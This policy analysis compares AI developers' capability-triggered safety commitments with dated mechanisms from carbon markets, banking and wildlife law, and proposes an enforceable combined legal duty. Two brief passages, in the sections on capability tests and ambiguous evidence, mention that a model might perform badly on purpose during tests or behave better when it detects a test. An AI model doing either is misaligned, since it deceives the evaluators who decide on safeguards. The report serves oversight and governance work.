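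The Commission says the reserve needs new settings because the market is shrinking, which is a fair argument for revising any fixed threshold. A surplus of 833 million allowances is a larger share of the market when the cap is near zero than when it is high, so a threshold that made sense in 2019 may not make sense in 2035. The shrinking market is a weaker argument for lowering the cap more slowly. The research institute Öko-Institut warns in *Out of balance* (2026) that a higher cap could weaken the price signal and leave industry dependent on polluting equipment.

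### Banks: recovery plans and capital buffers

Banks resemble AI developers more closely than carbon markets do, because a bank can fail suddenly and the damage can spread to people who had no dealings with it. European banks must write a recovery plan that explains how they would restore their finances in a crisis, and update it at least once a year.

Each plan sets levels for indicators such as the bank's liquidity. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains that when an indicator crosses one of these levels, the bank must start an escalation process and assess which actions in its plan to take. Managers have to refer the problem to people with the authority to respond, but the bank doesn't have to take any particular action.

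The EBA (2021) also says that if supervisors relax some of their requirements during a crisis that affects the whole financial system, a bank should not automatically loosen its own indicators to match. It may do so only in justified cases and with the supervisor's agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, can revise their capability thresholds without outside agreement.

The weakness is that banks help choose the alert levels. One respondent argued in the EBA's *Response to consultation on draft revised Guidelines on recovery plans indicators* that banks should be free to set some of them below the minimum that supervisors require. Such an alert would go off only after the bank had fallen below the minimum, which makes it a poor early warning.

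A capital buffer leaves the bank less choice. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Basel III, the international standard that regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis, requires core capital worth at least 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and adds a buffer of 2.5% above that minimum. Regulators phased in the buffer by date, starting at 0.625% in 2016 and adding the same amount each year until it reached 2.5% in 2019.

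A bank that falls into its buffer can keep operating but must keep more of its earnings:

| Core capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Share of earnings that the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| More than 7% | No minimum |
| More than 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% |
| More than 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
| More than 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €6 billion of core capital and €1 billion of earnings. Its capital ratio is 6%, so it must keep €600 million of its earnings and can spend at most €400 million on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. If its capital fell to €5 billion, it could not pay out anything. The limit penalises the bank's owners and helps to rebuild its capital, since the earnings it keeps are added to that capital.

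The penalty can also discourage banks from using their buffers when supervisors want them to. When the pandemic began in 2020, supervisors encouraged banks to use their buffers and keep lending, but many were reluctant, partly because they feared the payout limits and investors' reaction. Buffers that banks are reluctant to use help less in a crisis than their size suggests. Karnofsky described a related pressure at Anthropic under its old halt condition. An AI developer under that pressure has more room to reconsider what the evidence means than a bank, which has to raise capital or lend less because a common formula determines its ratio.

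### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What has a date | What sets off action | Who measures | Is the consequence automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss carbon levy | Emissions targets for particular years | Emissions above the target | Federal offices | Yes, until the levy reached 120 francs |
| Thames Estuary 2100 | Regular reviews | Sea level and other indicators nearing the point where defences must change | Public bodies | No, people must make a decision |
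| EU Market Stability Reserve | A cap that falls each year and an annual count | A surplus above 833 million or below 400 million allowances | European Commission | Yes |
| Bank recovery plan | Yearly updates | An indicator crossing a level that the bank has set | The bank, with a supervisor reviewing the plan | Escalation is, but the remedy is not |
| Bank capital buffer | A phase-in from 2016 to 2019 | Core capital falling into the buffer | The bank under common rules, with checks by auditors and supervisors | Yes, limits on payouts |

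The Swiss levy is the most direct example of a missed date acting as a trigger. AI developers have set deadlines for safeguard goals, but missing one has had no fixed consequence. Anthropic, for example, retired its constitution goal after the deadline had passed. A rule like the Swiss one would have set the consequence in advance, such as a longer wait before the company trained its next model. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a safeguard was working on 1 January than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

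But the Swiss rule took effect only after the country had missed a target, which happened six times. Such a delay is tolerable for carbon dioxide because later cuts still help. If a safeguard against biological weapons is late, the harm may happen before the consequence for missing the deadline takes effect. A missed-date trigger for AI would therefore need deadlines well before the danger is expected, as well as a halt condition in case the danger came first.

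The small size of the consequence probably helped too. A rise of 12 or 24 francs was unwelcome but bearable, so the government could impose it repeatedly. The reserve and the capital buffer are also mild near the threshold and stricter further from it. An AI halt condition usually has no milder step, so a developer near the threshold has a strong reason to argue that it hasn't crossed it.

The Thames method also allows for uncertain lead times. If a barrier could take 20 to 30 years, cautious planners subtract 30 years from the date it will be needed. An AI developer that thinks a safeguard will take 9 to 18 months could set its warning level to allow 18 months. This would put the developer's estimate in writing, where others could question it, though it doesn't solve the problem of safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

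### Where capability tests fall short

The Swiss levy, the Thames plan and the carbon reserve all depend on quantities measured by public bodies, not by the people who pay more when those quantities are too high. Outside measurement isn't essential, though. Banks calculate their own capital, but they use common definitions, and auditors and supervisors can check the result.

AI developers mostly run the tests that decide whether their own commitments apply. Having an outside body run the tests would remove this conflict of interest, but the results would still be harder to interpret than the measurements in these cases. Capability has no common unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A model's score can also depend on the tester's technique, unlike a tide gauge reading, and a model might perform badly on purpose.

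Switzerland's weather correction shows that a good measurement can be complex. The raw figures showed the wrong trend in 2013, but statisticians knew how cold weather affects heating and could adjust for it by a published method. AI testers have no comparable correction for a technique they failed to try. Their measurements are also much more uncertain. A difference of 0.6 percentage points decided the Swiss levy for 2016, whereas METR's range for how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ran from far below the threshold to far above it.

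Some things in AI are easier to check, including the computing power used in training, pretraining loss, the length of a waiting period and whether a safeguard met its deadline. But they are less closely related to danger. The models with equal loss, for example, had very different abilities. Bank regulators accept a similar compromise. A capital ratio does not measure the chance that a bank will fail, and banks have failed with ratios above the minimum. Regulators still use it, alongside indicators that require more judgement, because they can calculate it on a known day and act on the result.

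## How can each kind of commitment be evaded, and what makes it enforceable?

A voluntary emissions target has a known deadline, but unlike a bank's capital ratio, it has no supervisor who must act on the result. The company that set the target usually also measures the result and decides whether to disclose it.

### Four ways around a date

The simplest way to avoid missing a target is to replace it with a later one. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements that year. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Deferral can look like ambition because the later target is often bigger, but the company keeps using up the carbon budget in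 the meantime.

A company can also choose a base year in which its emissions were unusually high. Suppose the hypothetical manufacturer now emits 10 million tonnes a year but emitted 12 million in one busy year. A 42% cut from that year would let it emit 6.96 million tonnes, only 30% less than it emits now. SBTi's new standard makes this harder by requiring companies to use the most recent year with complete data, though a company could still set its target just after a busy year.

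Offsets let a company pay someone else to cut or remove emissions and subtract the result from its own total. The manufacturer could keep emitting 10 million tonnes, buy credits for 4.2 million and report 5.8 million, without changing anything in its factories. According to *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), unclear plans of this kind blur the line between decarbonisation and attempted compensation. Land-based removals can also be reversed, for example when a forest burns. Corporate money can still help conservation a lot, so a sensible rule would make companies report their own cuts and their credits separately.

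Finally, a company can simply stop talking about its target.

### What happened to the targets for 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed up on the expired targets of 1,041 companies. They used data from CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world's total.

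| Outcome | What the company had reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Full progress, or a target marked as achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | A result in 2021 that fell short | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | Nothing on the target in 2021, and no earlier success | 320 | 30.7% |

The researchers left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so the 320 companies were still answering its survey but no longer reporting on their 2020 targets.

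Some of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. But where a company had promised an absolute cut, the researchers could work out the result from its disclosed emissions, and 63.2% of those companies would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 companies fell short, including those that reported it. That is 28% of the sample, more than three times the share that reported falling short. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

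Companies that missed their targets rarely suffered for it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 acknowledged the miss. The media covered three of the misses, all by companies that had acknowledged them. The researchers found no significant overall reaction from investors, the media or environmental rating agencies. However, the companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

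Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx, two of the three companies in the news, fell by about 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expected returns around the time of the articles. These two cases are weak evidence that the penalty falls mainly on companies that are honest about failing.

A general duty to disclose environmental information may not stop companies' targets from disappearing. In countries with such a duty, 34% of targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that reports of success may be less reliable where disclosure is voluntary. They recommend requiring companies to disclose their targets and yearly progress, and suggest fixed announcement dates like those for company earnings.

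The companies in the study reported their own successes and had better environmental records than other companies that report to CDP, so the wider record could well be worse.

### Moving the threshold

A developer can evade a capability-triggered commitment in different ways from a dated target. Under the rule "if C ≥ K, then S ≥ R", it can raise the threshold K, underestimate the capability C or lower the required safeguards R. Most examples here come from Anthropic because it publishes a log of its changes with reasons, which makes it easier to criticise than a developer that explains less.

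It changed its thresholds four times in 2026:

| Date | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work | Only the more advanced AI research threshold remained |
| 2 April | Specified that the rate of progress in capabilities must double | Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| 26 May | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | The question is now whether a model can replace scarce specialists |
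| 8 July | Specified that progress must speed up overall | AI that merely offsets a slowdown does not count |

The July change is the subtlest. Suppose capabilities normally improve by 10 points a year, but would now improve by only 5 without AI's help. If AI keeps the rate at 10, it has doubled what progress would otherwise have been, but under the July wording the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace could be a reason to expect more of the same. That is reasonable, but half of the progress in this example would depend on AI, and the pace could jump if whatever was slowing progress went away.

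Each of the three changes to the AI research rule removed a way of triggering it. Anthropic still announced in November that it had met the threshold under the July wording, which is hard to reconcile with simple evasion. But by then, crossing the threshold no longer obliged the company to stop, so the announcement is weak evidence of how it would treat a crossing that imposed greater burdens on it.

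Developers can also relax the safeguards a commitment requires. In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release its first model under ASL-3 protections, it changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its filters. The argument is plausible, but the company weakened the requirement just before having to meet it.

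Some revisions correct mistakes. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and decided that reaching it should prompt further tests instead. If the company had been unable to change the rule, it might have spent months protecting against the wrong thing.

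The timing of a change and who approved it are better evidence of whether it is a correction or an evasion than its wording, which rarely shows the difference. A threshold moved before the relevant tests, with the consent of someone who gains nothing from the move, deserves more trust than one the developer moves after seeing a worrying result. A law could allow revisions but keep the old threshold for any model the developer had already trained.

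### Weak tests and reasons not to look

A developer can evade a capability-triggered commitment without changing the threshold, by testing too poorly to detect that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's original policy included a figure of 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities during tests. In 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort expected of attackers. The new standard is more realistic, since attackers won't stop at 1%. But it is harder to enforce, because an auditor could check the old figure against computing records and must now judge how much effort to expect from attackers.

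In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that capability thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. Without the promise, a developer can reach one threshold before anyone has agreed how to recognise the next.

Developers have less reason to investigate if only their own findings can trigger their duties. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If staff start using such a model in January but the company doesn't reach that conclusion until June, the analysis isn't due until July, six months after the risk began. If the company never reaches that conclusion, no deadline applies.

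Anthropic has some protection against this. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, protects employees who report breaches, and shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff. An employee who thought the company was avoiding a question could therefore object. But the objection would go to the company, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

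Outside checks on Anthropic are narrow. About once a year, it commissions a third party to examine whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. An outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if Anthropic's trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether the omitted information is important enough to require a review.

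Under this wording, a highly capable model is one that crosses the AI research threshold. But Anthropic based the finding it announced in November on its overall progress and future models, not on any existing model, so it is unclear whether the duties attached to highly capable models have begun.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Anthropic's duties to delay, by contrast, arise only in certain competitive situations, and it is hard to establish that those situations exist.

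One of Anthropic's duties arises only if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or will soon have them, can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. A single careless company can therefore prevent the duty from arising. If there were four such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic would also need evidence about each competitor, and a secretive one could withhold it.

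Anthropic's other duty to delay applies when it is clearly ahead and ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company acknowledges it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

These clauses answer Anthropic's objection to pausing on its own, but they make a promise much harder to enforce. A court would have to decide what one company's model could do, what several rivals' models could do, and how well those rivals had protected their models.

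### What independent graders found

The most detailed grading of these policies comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

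The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or clearly specified which capabilities would make it pause development. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight policies, but it recorded whether such conditions were present, whereas SaferAI graded their quality.

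These grades predate the 2026 rewrites. They also measure what companies have written down, so a company can score well for a promise it later drops. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports test the company's reasoning against internal evidence, which is more informative, but they cover one subject at one company and give no score.

### What could a court establish?

Proving that a company missed a dated target requires the target, the date and the result. The 2020 study shows that the result may be missing, so a law has to require the company to publish it. The law also has to attach legal consequences to a miss. Under the EU's deleted duty of best efforts, a company could have missed its 2030 target without breaking the law.

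A missed trigger is harder to prove than a missed date. The claimant must show that the model had the capability, when it acquired it, and that the required safeguards were absent after that. Even showing the capability can be difficult. Anthropic's AI research threshold, for example, is a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR's own estimate was about 2. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that something is more likely than not. When the estimate is at the threshold, the odds are about even, so whoever had the burden of proof would probably lose.

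A court could order a company to hand over documents that the public can't see, but those documents might not settle the question. METR saw a lot of confidential evidence at Anthropic and reported that much of what the company redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A company's admission that it has crossed a threshold is much easier to use. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors in one amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and later told them that it had. Two such statements could date a crossing quite closely. But if legal duties depended on admissions, companies would have good reason not to make them.

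Whether a court can enforce a promise also depends on which document contains it. A California law requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under that law unless the company repeats it in those documents.

### The fish plan that required only meetings

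American courts have ruled on adaptive management plans, which resemble capability triggers. In these plans, an agency that is unsure how a project will affect wildlife promises to monitor the effects and adjust. The leading example of such a ruling is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

The case concerned the delta smelt, a small threatened fish that lives in the delta inland from San Francisco Bay. Two government projects pump water out of the delta, and the pumps kill smelt. The operators planned to raise the maximum rate at one intake by 27%, and eventually by 54%. Meanwhile, an index of the smelt population had fallen from 863 in 1999 to 74 in 2004, its lowest value on record.

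Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardise a threatened species. The US Fish and Wildlife Service accepted that the pumping would harm the smelt but concluded that existing protections and a new monitoring plan would avoid or minimise the harm.

The plan had six triggers, including the presence of spawning females and how close the fish were to the pumps. When conditions reached a trigger, a working group would decide whether it needed to meet. It could then recommend one of four responses, such as pumping less, to a management team. The group did not have to recommend anything, and the team did not have to accept the group's recommendations.

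California's water department defended this flexibility, arguing that nobody could reliably estimate the smelt population and that fixed responses would stop experts from using their judgement. The trigger for young fish in May and June was zero, so catching a single one would set it off. The department said this trigger was meant to alert people to conditions that might call for action, not to cause a meeting every time.

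Judge Oliver Wanger agreed that adaptive plans need flexibility, but found "absolutely no certainty that any needed smelt protection actions will be taken". Even if the people running the plan were doing a good job, the plan did not require them to. The department had offered evidence that triggers led to two protective actions in 2005, but Wanger excluded it because it came after the decision under review.

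Wanger relied partly on *Center for Biological Diversity v. Rumsfeld* (2002), in which an Arizona court considered an Army base's groundwater pumping, which threatened a river. The Army had listed water-saving measures it might take, without saying which it would carry out, by when, or how much water they had to save. The court called them "merely suggestions" and required protective measures to be specific and certain to occur, with deadlines or other enforceable obligations.

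Adaptive plans can meet that standard. The California court contrasted the smelt plan with one from *National Wildlife Federation v. Babbitt* (2000), under which developers near Sacramento paid a conservation fee for every acre they built on. Officials could change the fee as they learned more about the protected species, but developers had to pay it in the meantime.

The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Opinions for the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta* reports that the court sent the smelt opinion back to the agency and found that the opinion's limits on fish deaths relied on inadequate data. *Consolidated Delta Smelt Cases* (2010) describes a much more definite rule in the replacement opinion, which kept the flow in two river channels between −1,250 and −5,000 cubic feet per second. Negative numbers mean that the water runs backwards towards the pumps. The rule could take effect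 when the water reached 12 °C or a survey caught a female that had already spawned. It ended on 30 June, or when water at one intake reached 25 °C.

Water users then challenged the numbers. Wanger found in 2010 that officials had not justified them properly, but an appeals court largely reversed that ruling in 2014. Precise rules don't prevent lawsuits, but in this case the dispute had moved from whether anyone had to act to whether the numbers were justified.

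These cases concern federal agencies with duties under a strict statute, so they do not make a company's voluntary AI policy enforceable. They are still a useful guide to what a legislator would have to write into a law.

### Four requirements for an enforceable trigger

A trigger that a court can enforce needs an observable condition, a required action, a deadline counted from when the condition is met, and a named party to judge the facts.

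| Rule | Observable condition | Required action | Deadline | Judge of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First smelt plan | Six indicators | None, beyond considering a response | None | Groups of officials |
| Replacement smelt rule | Water temperature or signs of spawning | Keep river flows within limits | From the start of the condition | Wildlife officials, whom a court can review |
| OpenAI's High threshold for biology | The company's reading of its tests | Sufficient safeguards | Before release | OpenAI's leadership |
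| Anthropic's AI research threshold | The company's estimate of its own progress | Security and monitoring work, but no halt | Dates for some of the work, none that runs from the crossing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

The condition can be something other than the danger itself. Officials used water temperature because smelt spawn at certain temperatures and anyone with a thermometer can measure the temperature. For AI, the condition could be a score on a test the regulator chooses in advance. It could also be the developer's failure to show by a set date that its model lacks the capability, which would move the burden of proof to the company that has the evidence.

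The required action has to change what the developer does. Writing a report or convening a committee can help people decide, but a developer could do both and carry on as before. The law can leave room for judgement by offering a choice of measures, with a default that applies if the developer doesn't choose in time.

The deadline in a capability-triggered commitment should run from the test result, because a company can indefinitely put off "determining" that its model has reached the threshold. For example, a law might give a developer 14 days after a model reaches a set score to switch on specified filters or withdraw the model. The records would show when the model reached the score and when the developer acted.

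Whoever judges whether a developer has crossed a capability threshold needs access to unredacted evidence and no stake in the answer. Anthropic itself says that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether the case was good enough. The same body should approve changes to the threshold, because a developer that can change it alone can avoid its commitment without disputing the evidence.

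## Could one legal plan duty require both?

The EU, California and New York have each written capability-triggered commitments into AI rules that also set dates, mostly for documents. None of the three requires a developer to have a particular safeguard working by a particular date.

### What present law dates and what it triggers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explains that companies can also show compliance in other ways.

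A signatory must write a framework that sets risk tiers, which are capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and for each risk at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre lists the risks that the Code singles out: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A signatory must set tiers for all of these, including cyber offence, for which Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold.

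The Code also contains a halt condition, which lets a signatory go on developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or attackers defeat the safeguards. If the risks aren't acceptable, the signatory must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protection and assess it again. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" be unacceptable, but the Code doesn't define "soon".

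The closest equivalent to a dated pathway is a forecast. For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys and joint estimates with other companies, but the developer must explain its assumptions. If the estimate moved from 2029 to 2027, for example, the developer would have to update its framework, but no safeguard would automatically become due two years earlier. The Code also states that what companies tell the regulator about future developments is subject to change.

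California's Senate Bill 53 leaves more to the developer. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses those thresholds. METR explains that the commitments in the framework are legally binding. A developer therefore must halt only if its framework promises to, which gives companies a good reason to keep their commitments modest. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

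New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped a requirement for third-party audits.

| Rules | What has a date | What sets off action | Who chooses the thresholds |
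|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Framework assessment at least every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions; an estimate of when the next tier will arrive | Risks that are unacceptable, or soon will be, lead to restrictions and more safeguards | The developer, within the Code's requirements |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly framework update; publication within 30 days of a material change; quarterly risk reports | Whatever the developer's framework provides | The developer |
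| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Whatever the developer's framework provides | The developer |

California and New York require a company to write a framework and follow it, and they add reporting duties. The EU Code also regulates what goes into the framework, although the developer still judges whether its own risks are acceptable.

The laws differ as much in enforcement as in content. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier text, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York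 Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states' framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for such a company.

The Commission has started to use its powers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The future of the American laws is less certain, because an executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency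 Amid Federal Preemption Debate*).

### A specimen duty

A combined duty could take most of its parts from existing rules. The illustrative version below would apply to frontier developers and require a regulator to approve each plan.

| Part | What the developer would have to do | Model in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dated safeguard goals | Have each listed safeguard working by a set date, whatever its models can do by then | The five-yearly targets in the EU's deleted climate duty; Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap |
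| Thresholds, safeguards and a halt | Have specified safeguards working before a model crosses a threshold, or stop | OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds; the EU Code |
| A forecast that moves the dates | Publish every six months when it expects to cross each threshold, and bring its deadlines forward if the capability is coming sooner | The EU Code's estimates; decision dates on the Thames |
| A default for ambiguous evidence | Act as if the model has crossed the threshold unless it can show otherwise | Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautions in 2025 |
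| Fixed reviews and limits on weakening | Review the plan every year, and get the regulator's consent before relaxing it | SBTi's five-year cycles; European bank recovery plans |
| Outside verification and stated consequences | Let an independent body check the evidence, and accept a penalty fixed in advance for a missed date | Outside checks on bank capital; the Swiss carbon levy |

The dated goals should cover safeguards that will be useful against many dangers, such as protection against theft and searchable records of what AI systems do inside the company. A filter against one kind of attack is a riskier choice. The goals should also require developers to have a working test for the next capability threshold, which would make the trigger less likely to fail for lack of a way to recognise a crossing.

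The halt should come in steps. At a first warning, the developer might offer the model only to vetted customers. If the model crossed the threshold without the required safeguards, the developer would stop general release and wide internal use, and for the most dangerous capabilities it would stop training too. As with the gradual limits on bank dividends, small early steps would give the developer less reason to dispute the threshold.

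For the forecast to affect the deadlines, the law needs a formula. One possibility is:

*New deadline = the earlier of (the old deadline) and (the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of a crossing)*

The 10% figure is a choice about how much risk to accept. If lawmakers used the median forecast, the capability would arrive before the deadline half the time, even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated. With 10%, that would happen one time in ten, but developers would finish many safeguards long before anyone needed them. A later forecast wouldn't automatically move the deadline back, so the developer would have to ask the regulator for an extension.

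If a developer's new forecast moves a deadline to 12 months away, but the safeguard takes 18 months to build, a fine for missing the deadline would punish the developer for publishing an honest forecast. The law could suspend the fine for as long as the work takes, if the developer starts at once and a verifier confirms its progress. The halt would still apply if the capability arrived before the safeguard was ready.

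Lawmakers would have to say how much proof a developer needs to avoid the default on ambiguous evidence. They might require it to show at least a 90% chance that its model is below the threshold. If the threshold were 2, a developer whose estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 could not show that.

This default could keep a harmless model off the market for years, so a halt based on ambiguous evidence should lapse after six months unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons. The Joint Research Centre's proposal to combine capability triggers with safety benchmarks may help, because a regulator could allow more use of a possibly dangerous model that did well on good safety tests. But the centre says these benchmarks are still being developed, and a model that detects a test might behave better during it than afterwards.

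Existing rules do little to stop a developer from weakening its plan. The EU Code requires a developer to log how and why its framework changed, and the changed framework must be at least "state-of-the-art". California law, as Davis Polk describes it, requires a developer to publish a material change within 30 days. Neither rule requires anyone's consent. Under the specimen duty, stricter terms would take effect immediately, while looser ones would need approval and would not apply to models the developer had already trained.

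Verification is the least developed part. The EU Code asks companies to use independent outside evaluators but lets them go without in certain conditions if they explain why. In June 2026, the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and well qualified these evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). In a July bill text, the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) provides for licensed organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

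Licensing doesn't determine who chooses and pays the verifier. A company that can hire a different verifier next year has some power over the result. The regulator could appoint verifiers itself and recover the cost from developers, much as New York plans to charge large developers to fund its oversight.

For each month a safeguard was late, the developer might have to wait another 30 days before releasing its next model. Fines would be the fallback for a company that hid evidence or ignored a halt.

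### Three ways it could go

Suppose the duty starts in month 0 and covers a safeguard that takes 18 months to build. The developer's first forecast gives a 10% chance of a crossing by month 30, so month 30 is the deadline and work must start by month 12. With a trigger alone, the developer would have six months' warning. As before, all the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that developers obey every halt.

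In the first case, the capability arrives early. At the month 6 review, the forecast gives a 10% chance that the developer's model will cross the threshold by month 20. The developer starts work at once but can't finish until month 24. The model crosses the threshold in month 21, so the halt lasts three months. If the deadline had stayed fixed, work would have started in month 12 and finished in month 30, and the halt would have lasted nine months. With only a trigger, the warning would have come in month 15 and the halt would have lasted a year.

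The developer avoided six months of halt here because it revised the forecast in time. If it had seen nothing unusual until month 15, work would already have been under way for three months and the forecast would have made no difference.

In the second case, the capability arrives late, in month 72, so the safeguard that was ready in month 30 goes unneeded for 42 months. The developer has paid to build and maintain it, and may have to redesign it for models that work differently. If the 10% date has moved to month 50 by month 12 and the regulator agrees to an extension, the developer can put off most of the spending and shorten the unneeded period to 22 months. An extension saves very little if the work is nearly finished when the forecast changes.

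The hardest case is one in which, from month 20, the developer can't tell from its tests whether its model has the capability. Under the default, this counts as crossing the threshold, so general release stops until the safeguard is ready in month 30. If the developer immediately starts an eight-month laboratory trial and the result is reassuring, the halt ends in month 28, only two months sooner. The regulator would also have to decide in month 26, before the trial ended, whether to renew the halt.

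| What happens | Combined duty | Fixed dates without a halt | Trigger with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives in month 21 | 3-month halt | 9 months of exposure | 12-month halt |
| Capability arrives in month 72 | No halt; the safeguard waits up to 42 months | No halt; the safeguard waits 42 months | 12-month halt |
| Nobody can tell from month 20 | Up to a 10-month halt, perhaps for nothing | Up to 10 months of possible exposure | Possible exposure until someone proves a crossing |

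In all three cases, someone knows how to build the safeguard. If nobody does, there is no solid basis for expecting the dated goal to be met, and the halt could last indefinitely. The specimen duty would then require the regulator to revisit the question every six months and say publicly whether it would keep the model off the market or accept the risk. Officials would find that decision uncomfortable, but at present the company makes it.

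### Objections to a combined duty

Dates could become the real standard, with triggers ignored in practice. Missed deadlines are easier to prove than crossed capability thresholds, so managers and regulators would spend their time on the dates. A company that had met every deadline might also feel it had done its duty. To prevent this, the law should state that meeting a deadline is no defence to ignoring a halt, and verifiers should report on the two separately. The dated requirement for tests would also help. Some of the problem would remain, because a regulator with few staff will always prefer questions it can answer.

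Companies would also try to set themselves easy goals. American law already makes this easy, since a developer in California can comply by following its own undemanding framework. Under the specimen duty, a regulator would set the minimum list of safeguards. It could start with the best existing practice among developers on each point, a combination that would score higher than any one company's framework by SaferAI's grading. The EU Code's "state-of-the-art" standard works similarly, but it would rise slowly if every developer moved slowly.

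Developers would also have a subtler incentive to forecast slow progress, because doing so would give them later deadlines. But the same company may be telling investors, as Anthropic did in November, that progress is speeding up. A regulator could compare the two statements and ask for an explanation. It could also base deadlines on an industry-wide forecast, which the EU Code already lets companies use as evidence, so that no company would gain much by skewing its own forecast.

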